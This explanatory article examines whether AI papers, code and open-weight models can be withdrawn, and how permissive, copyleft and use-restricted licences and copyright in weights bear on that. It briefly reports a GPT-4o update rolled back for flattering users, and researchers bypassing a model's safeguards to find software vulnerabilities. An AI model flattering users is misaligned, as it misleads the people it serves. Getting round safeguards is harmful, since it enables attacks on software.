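# Whether published AI methods, code and models can be withdrawn, and how permissive open-source licences hold up

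## What it means to withdraw a published method, program or model

AI developers publish their work in three main forms. A research paper describes a method, and a code repository holds a program that implements it. Some developers also publish the trained model as files containing its weights, which are the numbers produced by training. The weights and the code that runs them together make up the model. Code and weights usually come with a licence, a standing permission for others to use them on set terms.

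An author may want to withdraw published work after finding a mistake, or a company may want to withdraw a model after learning that criminals are using it. A rights holder may complain about the work, or a government may decide that it should not have been released. How far any of them succeeds depends on whether the work is a method, a program or a model, and on whether they want to delete a web page, cancel a permission or destroy copies.

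### What a release hands over

Once a paper is published, the number of copies in circulation matters less than whether a competent reader can rebuild what it describes. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and released smaller versions first. Independent researchers built their own version, OpenGPT2, from OpenAI's technical reports alone, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Other papers give too little detail for this. When OpenAI published new models in 2025, it described their training data only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge".

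People use source code by copying it. A programmer who clones a repository from a site such as GitHub normally receives every file and the project's history, which is enough to continue the project if the original disappears. An unchanged copy on someone else's server is called a mirror, and a copy that other people develop separately is called a fork.

Weights are bulkier, but they copy just as easily. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, one of those 2025 releases, has 116.8 billion parameters in 60.8 gibibytes of data and fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). On the model hub Hugging Face, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* page offers the weights as fifteen files of four to five gigabytes each, along with configuration files, a tokenizer (which turns text into the units the model processes), the licence and a short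 usage policy. Training the model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip, but downloading the weights over a gigabit connection takes about nine minutes. Someone who downloads them doesn't need the money and machines to train a model, as someone working from a paper would.

### Four senses of taking it back

Suppose a laboratory releases a language model called Heron as a paper on a preprint server, a code repository under the Apache 2.0 licence and a weights file on a public hub. Six months later, the laboratory wants to withdraw all three.

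*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a fairly ordinary release of a family of models that handle text and other media. The developers released the weights and the training and evaluation code under Apache 2.0, and they identify every dataset they used. They distribute the weights through a gated download that records each user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy.

The laboratory can stop distributing Heron the same afternoon by deleting the repository, taking down the weights page and asking the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. This is withdrawal in the strict sense, and it is almost entirely within the publisher's control. Newcomers who follow the old link then have to look for a mirror, but people who already have the files are unaffected. If downloads were gated, as they are for Apertus, the laboratory would have a record of who agreed to the terms, but the Apache licence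 would still let those people pass the files on.

Ending the legal permission is a separate act, and it can happen without removing any copies. Revocation means that the licensor takes back permission from people who did nothing wrong, while termination means that the permission lapses because a user broke a condition. Apache 2.0 describes its copyright grant as perpetual and irrevocable, so the laboratory appears unable to revoke it for Heron's code, though the position may differ under licences that don't say "irrevocable". The laboratory can relicense, which means offering Heron 2 on stricter terms while copies of Heron 1 keep the old ones. Copyright protects the paper's text but not its ideas, which anyone can use without a licence unless a patent covers them.

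Recall goes further and means getting back, disabling or destroying the copies that other people hold. The laboratory cannot disable Heron's weights remotely, because they are data with no mechanism for contacting it and they run on a machine with no internet connection. It could write to the hosts of the mirrors it knows about, and a court could order a named company to delete its copy, but neither step would reach someone who saved the files to a drive and told no one.

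Even if a recall removed every copy of Heron, readers of the paper would still know the method. Other laboratories would have built it into their own models, and any of them with enough computing power could train something close to Heron again. The knowledge would become unusable only if people lost something else it requires, such as chips or data.

Any of these can happen without the others. A court might end the permission while thousands of copies keep running unlawfully. A licence can also remain valid after the program is gone, if the project's last host shuts down and nobody kept the files.

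### A service and a copy

A copy of Heron left the laboratory, but a developer can instead keep the weights on servers it controls and let people send requests over the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from a model that no outsider can use to one whose weights, data and code anyone may download and use without restriction. At the first four levels, outsiders never receive the weights. They may have an app, a programming interface or even the means to adapt the model to their own needs, but the developer can still change or withdraw any of these.

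OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service, in April 2025. It had finished rolling out the update on Friday the 25th, and by Sunday it had concluded that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full return to the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users had no copies of the withdrawn version, so they could not keep using it.

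Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI could not reverse. By their count, people were downloading the model more than three million times a month. They acknowledge that a developer who stops serving a model can make it much harder to get, but they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. A developer also cannot rely on filters shipped with the weights, because whoever runs the model can switch them off. OpenAI had warned in its model card on release day that determined attackers could retrain the model for harm and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

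A government can also force the withdrawal of a model if a company controls access to it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic, which had an interest in the result, tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. An order to one company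 could not have suspended a model of that kind for everybody.

A provider that can cut off access to a model may choose not to. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had bought. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed 12 November as the date and explained that the contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. The cut-off never took effect. OpenAI extended the access past November, and on 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that kept the models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The case is evidence that a provider can threaten to disconnect one customer and bargain over it. OpenAI could not make a comparable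 threat with gpt-oss-120b, because a customer that disliked OpenAI's terms could run the model on its own hardware.

Other companies also distribute OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* catalogue entry offers it under Nvidia's own model licence, with Apache 2.0 also noted, and that listing would remain if OpenAI deleted its own page. OpenAI has shown no sign of wanting to do so. In September 2026 its *gpt-oss-120b* page for developers still directed them to the download, so nobody has yet tested what withdrawing this model would achieve.

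The fullest official statement comes from a report by Bengio and colleagues, which drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. They call open-weight releases irreversible, and write that once the weights are available for public download nobody can carry out "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". Hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face can still remove a model, and they think this significantly hinders many casual malicious users, although motivated ones can obtain the model if somebody has rehosted or kept it. "Irreversible" therefore means that existing copies cannot all be recalled. A model can still be withdrawn with some effect, but evidence is needed to establish how much.

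The paper also notes that the host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Even well-meaning users may therefore keep using the flawed version.

### Permissive, copyleft and use-restricted licences

Permissive licences such as MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute a work, including inside a closed commercial product, on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 contains an express patent licence, which lapses for a user who sues over patents in the work, and the MIT text has neither clause, as the comparison in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) shows. Apache 2.0 also requires people to document their modifications, and the common three-clause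 BSD licence forbids them to use the original authors' names as an endorsement, according to the table in *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility* (2025). The 2026 comparison describes open-source licences in general as irrevocable, which is too broad, because the word appears in Apache 2.0 but MIT and BSD do not address the point.

Copyleft licences, the best known of which is the GNU General Public License (GPL), grant the same freedoms as permissive ones, but anyone who distributes a modified version must do so under the same licence and supply the source code. A company that modifies GPL software only for internal use has no such obligation. The condition matters most when a project changes owners or direction. A company can improve permissively licensed code and sell the result as a closed product, whereas any fork of GPL code that it distributes must stay open. Neither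 type of licence lets the original author control who uses a copy or for what purpose.

Use-restricted licences try to control what a model is used for. CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, a licence written for AI models, permits free copying and modification but forbids a list of uses, including medical advice, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list. Such licences fall outside the standard definition of open source, which the Open Source Initiative maintains, because one of its ten criteria rules out discrimination against fields of endeavour, as *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) explains. This is partly why Bengio and colleagues prefer "open-weight" to "open source" for most public models, including Meta's Llama, which has restrictive terms and comes without its training code. A user who ignores the list of forbidden uses may lose permission to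 use the model, but the file will still work.

Some publishers combine a permissive licence with a separate usage policy. OpenAI placed its 201-byte usage policy next to an Apache licence that contains no limits on use, and Apertus pairs Apache 2.0 with an acceptable-use policy. It is not obvious how the licence and the policy fit together in law, and *Apertus 1.5* expressly makes no claim that its documents are legally sufficient.

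### The licences on core AI software

A single open model relies on a lot of shared software. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with PyTorch and with code written for Triton, and the model's Hugging Face page has tags for Transformers and vLLM, two of the programs that can run it. AI infrastructure consists of this kind of software and the hubs that host models. Nearly all of the core items have permissive licences, and none in the table below has a copyleft licence.

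| Software | What it does | Licence | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Framework for building and training models | BSD, three-clause | Permissive |
| JAX | Library for numerical computing on AI chips | Apache 2.0 | Permissive |
| TensorFlow | Framework for building and training models | Apache 2.0 | Permissive |
| vLLM | Server that runs a trained model for many users at once | Apache 2.0 | Permissive |
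| Triton | Language and compiler for graphics-processor code (not Nvidia's server of the same name) | MIT | Permissive |
| llama.cpp | Program that runs models on ordinary computers | MIT | Permissive |
| Transformers | Hugging Face's library of model implementations | Apache 2.0 | Permissive |
| CUDA Toolkit | Nvidia's compilers and libraries for programming its chips | Nvidia's end-user agreement | Proprietary |

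The JAX entry matches the repository record in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. A PyTorch user who needed the licence's name for an internal approval could not find it in the licence file and asked on the project's forum, where another user read the text as three-clause BSD (*Question about PyTorch license or SPDX tag*). PyTorch also absorbed an older framework, Caffe2, whose contributors each kept the copyright in what they wrote. No single owner could therefore withdraw permission for all of PyTorch, even if the licence allowed it.

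CUDA is the one awkward exception, because the other programs in the table normally use it to run on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sets the terms for each new version, and its agreement lets developers redistribute only the components that Nvidia lists. Anyone may fork PyTorch and maintain the fork indefinitely, but to run it on Nvidia hardware in the usual way, they still need software that only Nvidia can license.

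## Whether a permissive licence on code can be revoked

A company that builds on PyTorch or vLLM depends on permission that the copyright holders gave for free. If they could revoke it at any time, the right to fork would be worth much less. Existing copies would still run, but anyone who kept copying, changing or distributing the code would risk infringing copyright, and a company with customers and assets is an easy target for a lawsuit.

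The evidence consists of licence texts, a statute, a few court decisions and lawyers' opinions. No court seems to have decided whether someone who releases code under an MIT or BSD licence can revoke it for a user who has followed its terms. Lawyers therefore use general rules of property and contract to predict what a court would do. A government can also use public law to forbid distribution that a licence permits.

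### The words of the three licences

Under Apache 2.0 each contributor grants "a perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable copyright license". The permission therefore has no end date ("perpetual"), and the contributor cannot cancel it ("irrevocable"). The lawyer Kyle Mitchell notes in *Two Kinds of "Relicensing"* that well-drafted recent licences explicitly rule out revocation, and that Apache's drafters did so in the middle of a long list.

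The MIT and BSD licences do not mention revocation, whereas some licences for AI models expressly reserve a right of withdrawal. The MIT text on Dell's *The MIT License* page does, however, expressly let users sublicense the software.

| Licence | Who receives the permission | Words on duration or revocation | Express right to sublicense | Words introducing the conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | "You", from each contributor | "perpetual", "irrevocable" | Yes | "provided that" |
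| MIT | "any person obtaining a copy" | None | Yes | "subject to" |
| BSD, three-clause | Nobody named | None | No | "provided that" |

### From a permission to a binding promise

*Copyright, Contract and FOSS* (McDonagh, 2013) quotes the lawyer Eben Moglen, who compares a licence to a dinner invitation. If the host sues a guest for trespass, the guest can answer that the host invited him, even though he signed nothing and paid nothing. Lawyers call this one-sided permission a bare licence. Ordinarily, whoever gives it can take it back at will, just as the host can ask the guest to leave during the meal.

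If an open-source licence is a bare licence, even the word "irrevocable" may not protect the user. McDonagh argues that outside a contract the word is "merely a 'promise'", which the licensor can break like any other promise made without getting something in return. He is discussing the GPL (the wording he quotes is from version 3, though he attributes it to version 2), but the argument would apply equally to Apache 2.0. Apache's wording is better for users, but they still need a legal reason why the author must honour it.

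The usual argument against revocation is that the licence is part of a contract, and nobody can drop a binding contract merely because they have changed their mind. Mitchell thinks that licences for open software nearly always arise from contracts. He reports that his discussions with other lawyers always reach much the same conclusion, that revoking an MIT or BSD grant at whim is probably hard and perhaps practically impossible.

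A contract in English or American law normally needs an offer, an acceptance and consideration, which is something of value that each side gives in exchange. The offer is easy to find, because the author posts the code with its terms. Acceptance is less certain, because users of open-source code rarely click a button to agree, so a court would have to infer agreement from their conduct. McDonagh notes that courts may be less willing to enforce terms that users accepted only by using the code.

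Scholars disagree most about whether users give consideration for the licence. According to McDonagh, Wacha argues that they do, by promising to keep notices and, under the GPL, to pass the code on under the same terms. Kumar replies that complying with these terms does not directly benefit the licensor. Zhu distinguishes people who only use the software from those who improve it and share their changes, so on Zhu's approach the answer could vary between users.

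These doubts matter more for a permissive licence than for the GPL, because a permissive licence requires so little of the user. Someone who runs MIT code on a private server, reports no bugs and never passes on a copy may give the author nothing, whereas a company that ships the code with its notice attached at least publicises the project.

The second answer, estoppel, doesn't need a contract. This doctrine of fairness can stop someone from going back on a promise after another person has reasonably relied on it and would suffer from the change. McDonagh, drawing on Zhu, suggests that a licensee could use it to prevent a full revocation. The licensee would have to show what it did in reliance on the licence, such as designing a product around the code or turning down a commercial alternative.

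Another argument against revocation is that each copy of the code carries the licence, and the MIT text grants permission to anyone who obtains a copy. A person who downloads the code from a mirror next year can therefore argue that the author has granted them a fresh permission, even if earlier users have lost theirs. Mitchell adds that an author could probably never track down every copy that still carries the old terms, and that people who read those terms can justifiably conclude that they may redistribute the code.

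### Existing users and newcomers

Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example had released Heron's code under the MIT licence instead of Apache 2.0, and two years later posted a notice revoking the licence. One company has been selling a product built on the code since the first month. A student has heard of Heron but has not yet downloaded it.

The company's strongest answer is estoppel, because it can prove what it spent and point to a public text that invited the spending. It doesn't need to persuade a judge that keeping a copyright notice counts as consideration. But estoppel protects reliance, so a court could let the company continue with its existing product while refusing to extend the permission to something quite new. The company should therefore argue contract as well, especially if it has distributed the code with its notices or contributed fixes, because a successful contract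 argument would preserve the whole licence.

The student is in a weaker position because they have spent nothing and accepted nothing. A person can ordinarily withdraw an offer before anyone accepts it, and the laboratory's notice would do that for anyone who knew about it. The fresh-grant argument is also circular here, because it assumes the laboratory is still willing to make new grants, and the notice ended that willingness. The student would do better to get a copy from the company. If the company's own licence has survived, the MIT text allows it to sublicense, so the student's permission could come from the company. Apache 2.0 also allows sublicensing, and the word "irrevocable" strengthens the company's position. BSD has no express right to sublicense, so a newcomer to revoked BSD code has the hardest case of the three.

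A revocation notice might do some damage even if it failed in court. Mitchell wonders whether a large company might one day spend its legal budget on enforcing a notice against a competitor, if only to force a delay. He also suspects that lawyers underestimate how much software distribution now depends on central package repositories and licensors' own websites, which could make a revocation easier to carry out in practice. He writes that companies have so far fended off rivals in other ways, mainly by relicensing later versions.

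### What the courts have decided

In a filing on the website of his project, JMRI, Robert Jacobsen describes his appeal in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* as the first in which an appellate court interpreted an open-source licence. JMRI had written DecoderPro, a program for configuring the chips that control model trains, and offered the files free under the Artistic License. Matthew Katzer's company sold a competing program, Decoder Commander, and admitted that it contained portions of DecoderPro. The Decoder Commander files left out the authors' names, the copyright notices, the reference to the licence, the origin of the files and any description of the changes.

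Jacobsen asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the copying while the case continued. The trial court refused because it read the licence as "intentionally broad" and thought that leaving out the notices might break a contract but did not infringe copyright. The appeal court had to decide whether the notice requirements were conditions or covenants. A condition limits the permission, so someone who ignores it is copying without a licence. A covenant is a separate promise, and breaking it leads only to a claim in contract. The difference mattered in practice because both sides conceded that there might be no way to calculate damages for a breach of contract over free software.

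Writing for the Federal Circuit in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, Hochberg (2008) held that the licence's requirements were conditions. The licence described itself as a statement of conditions and allowed copying "provided that" the user complied, a phrase that normally creates a condition under California law. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide on the injunction, which depended on whether Jacobsen was likely to win and would suffer irreparable harm.

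The judgment doesn't mention revocation. It helps users indirectly, because Hochberg treated compliance with open-source terms as consideration that deserved as much legal recognition as a fee. She listed what the licensor gained from it: traffic to the project's website, new collaborators and knowledge of how others had changed the code. An MIT user could quote that passage to argue that keeping the notice is consideration too. But she was explaining why a free licence deserves protection against people who break it, and the Artistic License asked for much more than MIT does. There is also some tension in the reasoning, because if the notice requirement is only a condition, users have not promised to do anything, and the arrangement looks a little more like the dinner invitation.

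Later litigation over Vizio's televisions has moved towards treating open-source licences as contracts. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation, bought a Vizio set containing GPL software, asked the company for the source code and was dissatisfied with the response. In October 2021 it sued in California as a purchaser, without claiming to own the copyright. It argued that the GPL is a contract that benefits people who receive the software. It sought no money, only "specific performance", meaning an order to hand over the code.

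Vizio tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that the GPL is only a copyright licence. On 13 May 2022 Judge Josephine Staton rejected that argument and returned the case to state court, according to the Linux news site LWN's *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* (2022). On 29 December 2023 the state court held that federal copyright law did not displace the contract claim and refused Vizio's request for judgment without a trial, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

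The later rulings were mixed. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025) reports that on 4 December 2025 the judge indicated that Vizio had a duty to provide the code, but warns that tentative rulings are not final. The order in the Superior Court of California's *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025) granted Vizio's motion on a separate point on 23 December. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* (2026), the judge concluded that version 2 of the GPL does not oblige a manufacturer to let owners reinstall modified software. In February 2026 she found it unsettled whether the purchaser had a right to enforce the licence and left the disputed facts to a jury, with trial set for August 2026.

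If courts accept that the GPL is a contract that recipients can enforce, a recipient would have firmer ground for holding the author to the licence too. The Vizio rulings only point in that direction. They concern a licence that requires distributors to supply source code, which is a much more obvious exchange than the MIT licence's requirement to keep its notice. The Conservancy also accused Vizio of breaking the terms, whereas in a revocation case an author would be trying to cancel the licence of someone who had obeyed them.

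### Losing the licence by breaking its terms

An author can act against a user who breaks the licence conditions without having a right to revoke the licence. BSD and Apache 2.0 both use "provided that", the phrase Hochberg relied on, and MIT's permission is "subject to" its conditions. A company that strips the copyright notice from MIT code and sells the result would therefore risk claims for both infringement and breach of contract. It can usually fix the breach at little cost by restoring the notice and distributing the corrected version, although it may still owe something for what it did before.

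One user's breach does not let the author revoke everyone else's permission. If the company had passed the code to a hundred customers, each could get a properly labelled copy elsewhere and comply with the licence from then on. Termination for breach therefore does little to help an author withdraw a whole program, particularly under licences that are so easy to obey.

The patent licence in Apache 2.0 has its own termination rule. Each contributor licenses the patents that its contribution would otherwise infringe. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the software infringes the user's own patent loses these patent licences for the software on the day of filing. McDonagh observes that Apache 2.0 may therefore not suit a business that wants to enforce software patents in this way.

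Suppose a chip company uses Heron under its original Apache licence, then sues a cloud provider, alleging that Heron's scheduling method infringes one of the chip company's patents. The chip company immediately loses the patent licences it received from the laboratory and every other contributor to Heron, any of whom could then sue it over their own patents. It keeps its copyright licence, so it can keep the code without infringing copyright. The cloud provider and all other users keep their patent and copyright licences. The clause deters users from suing each other over patents, but the laboratory cannot trigger it to take Heron back.

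### The attempt to write an irrevocable MIT licence

The MIT licence does not say whether it can be revoked, and the simplest fix would be to add the word "irrevocable". On 31 July 2025 the developer Jean-Sebastien Carle submitted an "Irrevocable MIT License" to the Open Source Initiative for approval. Carle (2025), in *License Review Submission*, complained that widely used libraries for Microsoft's .NET platform had switched to commercial terms after years of free distribution. He named seven projects, including AutoMapper and FluentAssertions, which began charging commercial users from version 8. By his account, no owner cancelled the permission for a version already released. The owners had changed later versions, added unwelcome features or fees, or in some cases removed old releases from public repositories.

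Carle proposed two clauses. One made the licence "perpetual, non-exclusive, and irrevocable" and forbade the copyright holder to revoke, modify or relicense any version released under it. The other forbade anyone to remove the software from public repositories solely to limit access to old versions, but it appeared in his explanation and not in the licence text he attached. He noted that no lawyer had reviewed his draft.

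Lawyers on the Initiative's mailing list then reviewed it. McCoy Smith (2025), replying in *License Review Submission*, had no objection to making a licence irrevocable and pointed out that Apache 2.0 already was, though Carle had doubted whether its copyright grant was clear on the point. Smith objected to the rest of the clause. He wrote that if an earlier version had been released under different terms, the author could not revoke those terms for people who had already received it. He also wrote that a ban on modifying the software conflicted with the third criterion of the open-source definition, and that calling a licence irrevocable made it unnecessary to add that the author may not revoke it.

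In the same *License Review Submission* thread, Josh Berkus asked whether a licence could compel an author to keep distributing a program. Pamela Chestek (2025), a lawyer, answered that it could, because copyright can trigger almost any obligation. For example, a contract could let someone copy her gardening book after watering her garden on Tuesday. She nevertheless thought that a licence requiring continued distribution should not count as open source, because it would burden authors with maintaining software long after its useful life and discourage them from publishing at all. She also thought the requirement was unnecessary, because other people can host copies.

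Carle explained on 15 August that he wanted users to be sure a free library would never become a paid one, because by then they might have built it deeply into their own products. Kevin Fleming replied that users would not be forced to accept a licence change, because software already in use keeps its original licence. Berkus (2025) agreed in *License Review Submission*, adding that the proposal seemed to impose copyleft obligations on authors without adopting copyleft. Carle withdrew the proposal on 18 August, in a message that Berkus quoted when closing the discussion.

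Smith's remark about earlier terms is as plain a statement as lawyers make on the subject, and it agrees with Mitchell's view, but neither cites a decided case to support it. Several of the owners in Carle's examples had a strong commercial reason to move users off the free versions, yet he did not accuse any of them of revoking an old licence.

### The right to end a grant after 35 years

Section 203 of the US Copyright Act lets an author end a copyright grant, even one described as "irrevocable", during a five-year window that normally opens 35 years after the grant. It applies to grants that the author made on or after 1 January 1978 and expressly includes non-exclusive licences, a category that covers all open-source licences. The author has this right "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary" and cannot waive it in advance.

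Congress had commercial bargains in mind. The House report, printed with the section in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, explains that authors negotiate from a weak position, partly because nobody can know what a work is worth until someone has exploited it. Its examples are contracts to stage a play and to publish a book. But nothing in the text excludes a programmer who deliberately gave the work away.

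To end a grant, the author must pick a date within the five-year window, serve a signed written notice two to ten years before that date, and record a copy with the Copyright Office before the date arrives. If the grant covers publication, the window opens 35 years after publication or 40 years after the grant, whichever comes first. For software that an author publishes and licenses on the same day, the window opens after 35 years under either rule. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Termination of Transfers and Licenses Under 17 U.S.C. §203* gives 25 years after the grant as the earliest time to serve notice in the ordinary case, which is 35 years less the maximum ten years' notice.

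The table shows the dates calculated for two individuals. One released a program under a permissive licence on 1 June 1988, and the other contributed code to PyTorch on 1 September 2017. In each case the code was published on the day the licence was granted.

| Step | Program of 1 June 1988 | PyTorch contribution of 1 September 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| First day to serve notice | 1 June 2013 | 1 September 2042 |
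| Earliest end of the grant | 1 June 2023 | 1 September 2052 |
| Last day to serve notice | 31 May 2026 | 31 August 2055 |
| Latest end of the grant | 31 May 2028 | 31 August 2057 |

If the 1988 program's author served no notice by 31 May 2026, the author can no longer end the licence, which continues for the rest of the copyright term. For programs released in the last months of 1988, the deadline falls in the last months of 2026.

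The PyTorch contributor would have to wait a long time to end the grant, and many contributors will never have the right to do so. Section 203 excludes works made for hire, which include code that employees write as part of their jobs, so neither Meta nor an engineer it paid to work on PyTorch could end the grant. Volunteers and students, for example, have the right if they owned what they wrote. If they have died, their spouses, children and grandchildren can exercise it under the statute's rules. If several authors made a single grant of a joint work, a majority of them must agree to end it. A contributor who made a separate grant could end it alone, but only for the code in that contribution.

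Suppose the contributor ends the grant on 1 September 2052. Anyone who had already made a derivative work under the licence, such as a modified version of PyTorch, may keep using it on the old terms but may not prepare new derivatives from the contributor's code. The House report gives the example of a film based on a play. Cinemas can keep showing the film after the playwright ends the grant, but the studio cannot remake it. Similarly, a company could keep its 2051 version of PyTorch, but a new version written in 2053 would have to leave out the contributor's lines or obtain new permission. The exception covers only derivative works, so it would not protect someone who redistributed the original lines unchanged. Copyright does not stop the maintainers from achieving the same function with different code, and they would have at least two years' warning in which to write it.

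The author must serve notice on the "grantee or the grantee's successor in title". This is simple when the grantee is a publisher, but a permissive licence has an unknown number of grantees. A Law Stack Exchange user wrote in a 2021 answer that it was unclear how an author could give this notice to the general public, and that they had found no news report or court case about anyone trying to terminate an open-source licence this way. The first notices under section 203 became possible in 2003, but authors who used the earliest popular open-source licences could not serve notice until about a decade later, so the lack of cases may partly reflect how recently the right arose.

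Another sentence in section 203 could help users whose licence does not mention revocation. Under it, a grant continues for the full copyright term, "if it does not provide otherwise", until someone terminates it under the section. An MIT user might argue that the author must therefore wait 35 years to end the licence. The author could reply that the sentence sets how long a valid grant lasts and does not change the ordinary rules on revocation. The House report fits the author's reading somewhat better, because it explains that the sentence covers cases where nobody uses the five-year window to terminate.

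### A comparison with Germany

A termination under section 203 affects only rights under US copyright law, so the PyTorch contributor's German rights would remain licensed after 2052. German contract law does not require consideration, so the objection that MIT users give too little in return would not apply in a German court, although the parties must still have agreed. McDonagh notes that if a user breaks a contract, the main remedies in Germany are damages, termination or both.

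German authors have a statutory power of recall as well, under section 42 of the Copyright Act. An author may take back a right of use if the work no longer reflects the author's convictions and the author can no longer reasonably be expected to let others exploit it. As in the United States, the author cannot waive this right in advance, but there is no 35-year wait. The author must pay the holder of the right appropriate compensation. A programmer who came to believe that a published AI tool was dangerous might try to invoke the section, but merely regretting having given the code away would probably not be enough. With a permissive licence, the programmer would also have to find the users, as in the United States, and might owe compensation to each of them.

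## Legal rights over model weights and published methods

Arguments about revoking a code licence rest on programmers' copyright in the code they write. Model weights may have no copyright owner, because a training run produces them, so a developer who licenses them may be permitting something everyone was already free to do.

If that is right, developers have less control over weights than over code. Revoking a licence would not affect someone who never needed permission to use the weights, so the word "irrevocable" in Apache 2.0 would matter much less for a weights file than for a program.

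### Whether anyone owns the numbers

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. In guidance from March 2023, the US Copyright Office compared prompting an AI system to instructing a commissioned artist, because the person says what they want and the machine determines how to produce it. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2024) apply the same reasoning to weights. Training starts with random numbers, which an algorithm adjusts to improve the model's predictions. Engineers choose the data and the method, but nobody chooses the value of any of the billions of parameters. Even researchers who want a model to take a certain political view collect text that reflects it and let training set the numbers.

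Their second argument would apply even if a court found that the weights had a human author. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection, and courts have refused to protect the purely functional parts of software. Weights are the numbers in a calculation that turns an input into an output, so a court could treat the whole file as functional.

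A developer could reply that courts do protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes, even though a compiler generates it and people cannot read it. Someone who downloads a model also copies the entire file, whereas the defendants in the cases about functional software had mostly copied an interface and written the rest themselves. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates a program that a person wrote, while model weights have no human-written original. This is convincing for the individual numbers but less so for the model as a whole, because engineers make many decisions about data and design, and a court might find enough creativity in those.

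The other routes to ownership look weaker:

- **The training data.** A developer might claim copyright in its selection of data. But taking everything available on the internet is not a creative selection, and the United States has no separate right in databases. Even a carefully filtered dataset would not necessarily give its owner rights over a model trained on it, because the model would have to be substantially similar to the dataset.
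- **Memorised text.** A developer could make a model memorise text that the developer owns, then argue that the weights contain a copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any company would try this, because authors suing AI companies make the same argument about their own books.
- **The code that runs the model.** This code probably has copyright protection, but users can run most weights with other software.

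No American court seems to have decided who owns a weights file. The nearest case is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, about an image that Stephen Thaler said his system had created by itself. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the courts upheld the refusal to register copyright in the image, and that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The rule that copyright requires a human author therefore stands, but Thaler claimed no creative contribution, whereas a laboratory would point to its engineers' work.

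Other countries could reach different answers, though Henderson and Lemley cite scholars who have raised similar doubts under Canadian and EU law. Since 1988, British law has treated the person who made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author if it has no human author. A laboratory could try to rely on this rule in an English court, but it would first have to show that weights are the kind of work the rule covers.

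### A contract with the person who clicked

Even without copyright, a licence may bind someone as a contract. American courts require little more than reasonable notice of the terms. The official download pages for Meta's Llama models and for Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, require users to click to accept their terms. But a contract binds only the people who made it. Henderson and Lemley observe that users regularly re-upload open models with the licence changed or missing, and they found a third-party website that offered Stable Diffusion without showing any terms.

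Suppose the laboratory had released Heron's weights under terms that forbade redistribution and required deletion on request. A student accepts the terms, downloads the file and puts it on a mirror, where a company finds it. The laboratory can sue the student for breach of contract, but it has no contract with the company, which never saw the terms. If the file were ordinary code, the laboratory could sue the company for copyright infringement, because infringement doesn't depend on a contract. If nobody owns copyright in the weights, the laboratory has no such claim and the company can keep the model.

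The student may also have a defence under section 301 of the Copyright Act, which overrides state-law rights equivalent to copyright. Contract law is state law, but in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) a federal appeals court held that rights under an ordinary contract between two parties are not equivalent to copyright, and many courts still follow that decision. According to Henderson and Lemley, courts in the Second and Sixth Circuits, and perhaps the Ninth, have since become more willing to strike down contract terms that recreate copyright where none exists. A ban on copying weights is an obvious candidate. Henderson and Lemley expect some narrow bans on harmful uses to be more likely to hold up. A promise to delete the file falls somewhere between the two, because copyright gives its owner control over copying but no general right to make people destroy lawful copies.

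Terms that protect the developer from competition are even more doubtful. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model or its outputs to improve other large language models. Courts may refuse to enforce such a clause under antitrust law, or under the doctrine of copyright misuse if the developer sues for infringement. Meta dropped the restriction in Llama 3.1 and instead required developers to begin the name of any model they built from it with "Llama".

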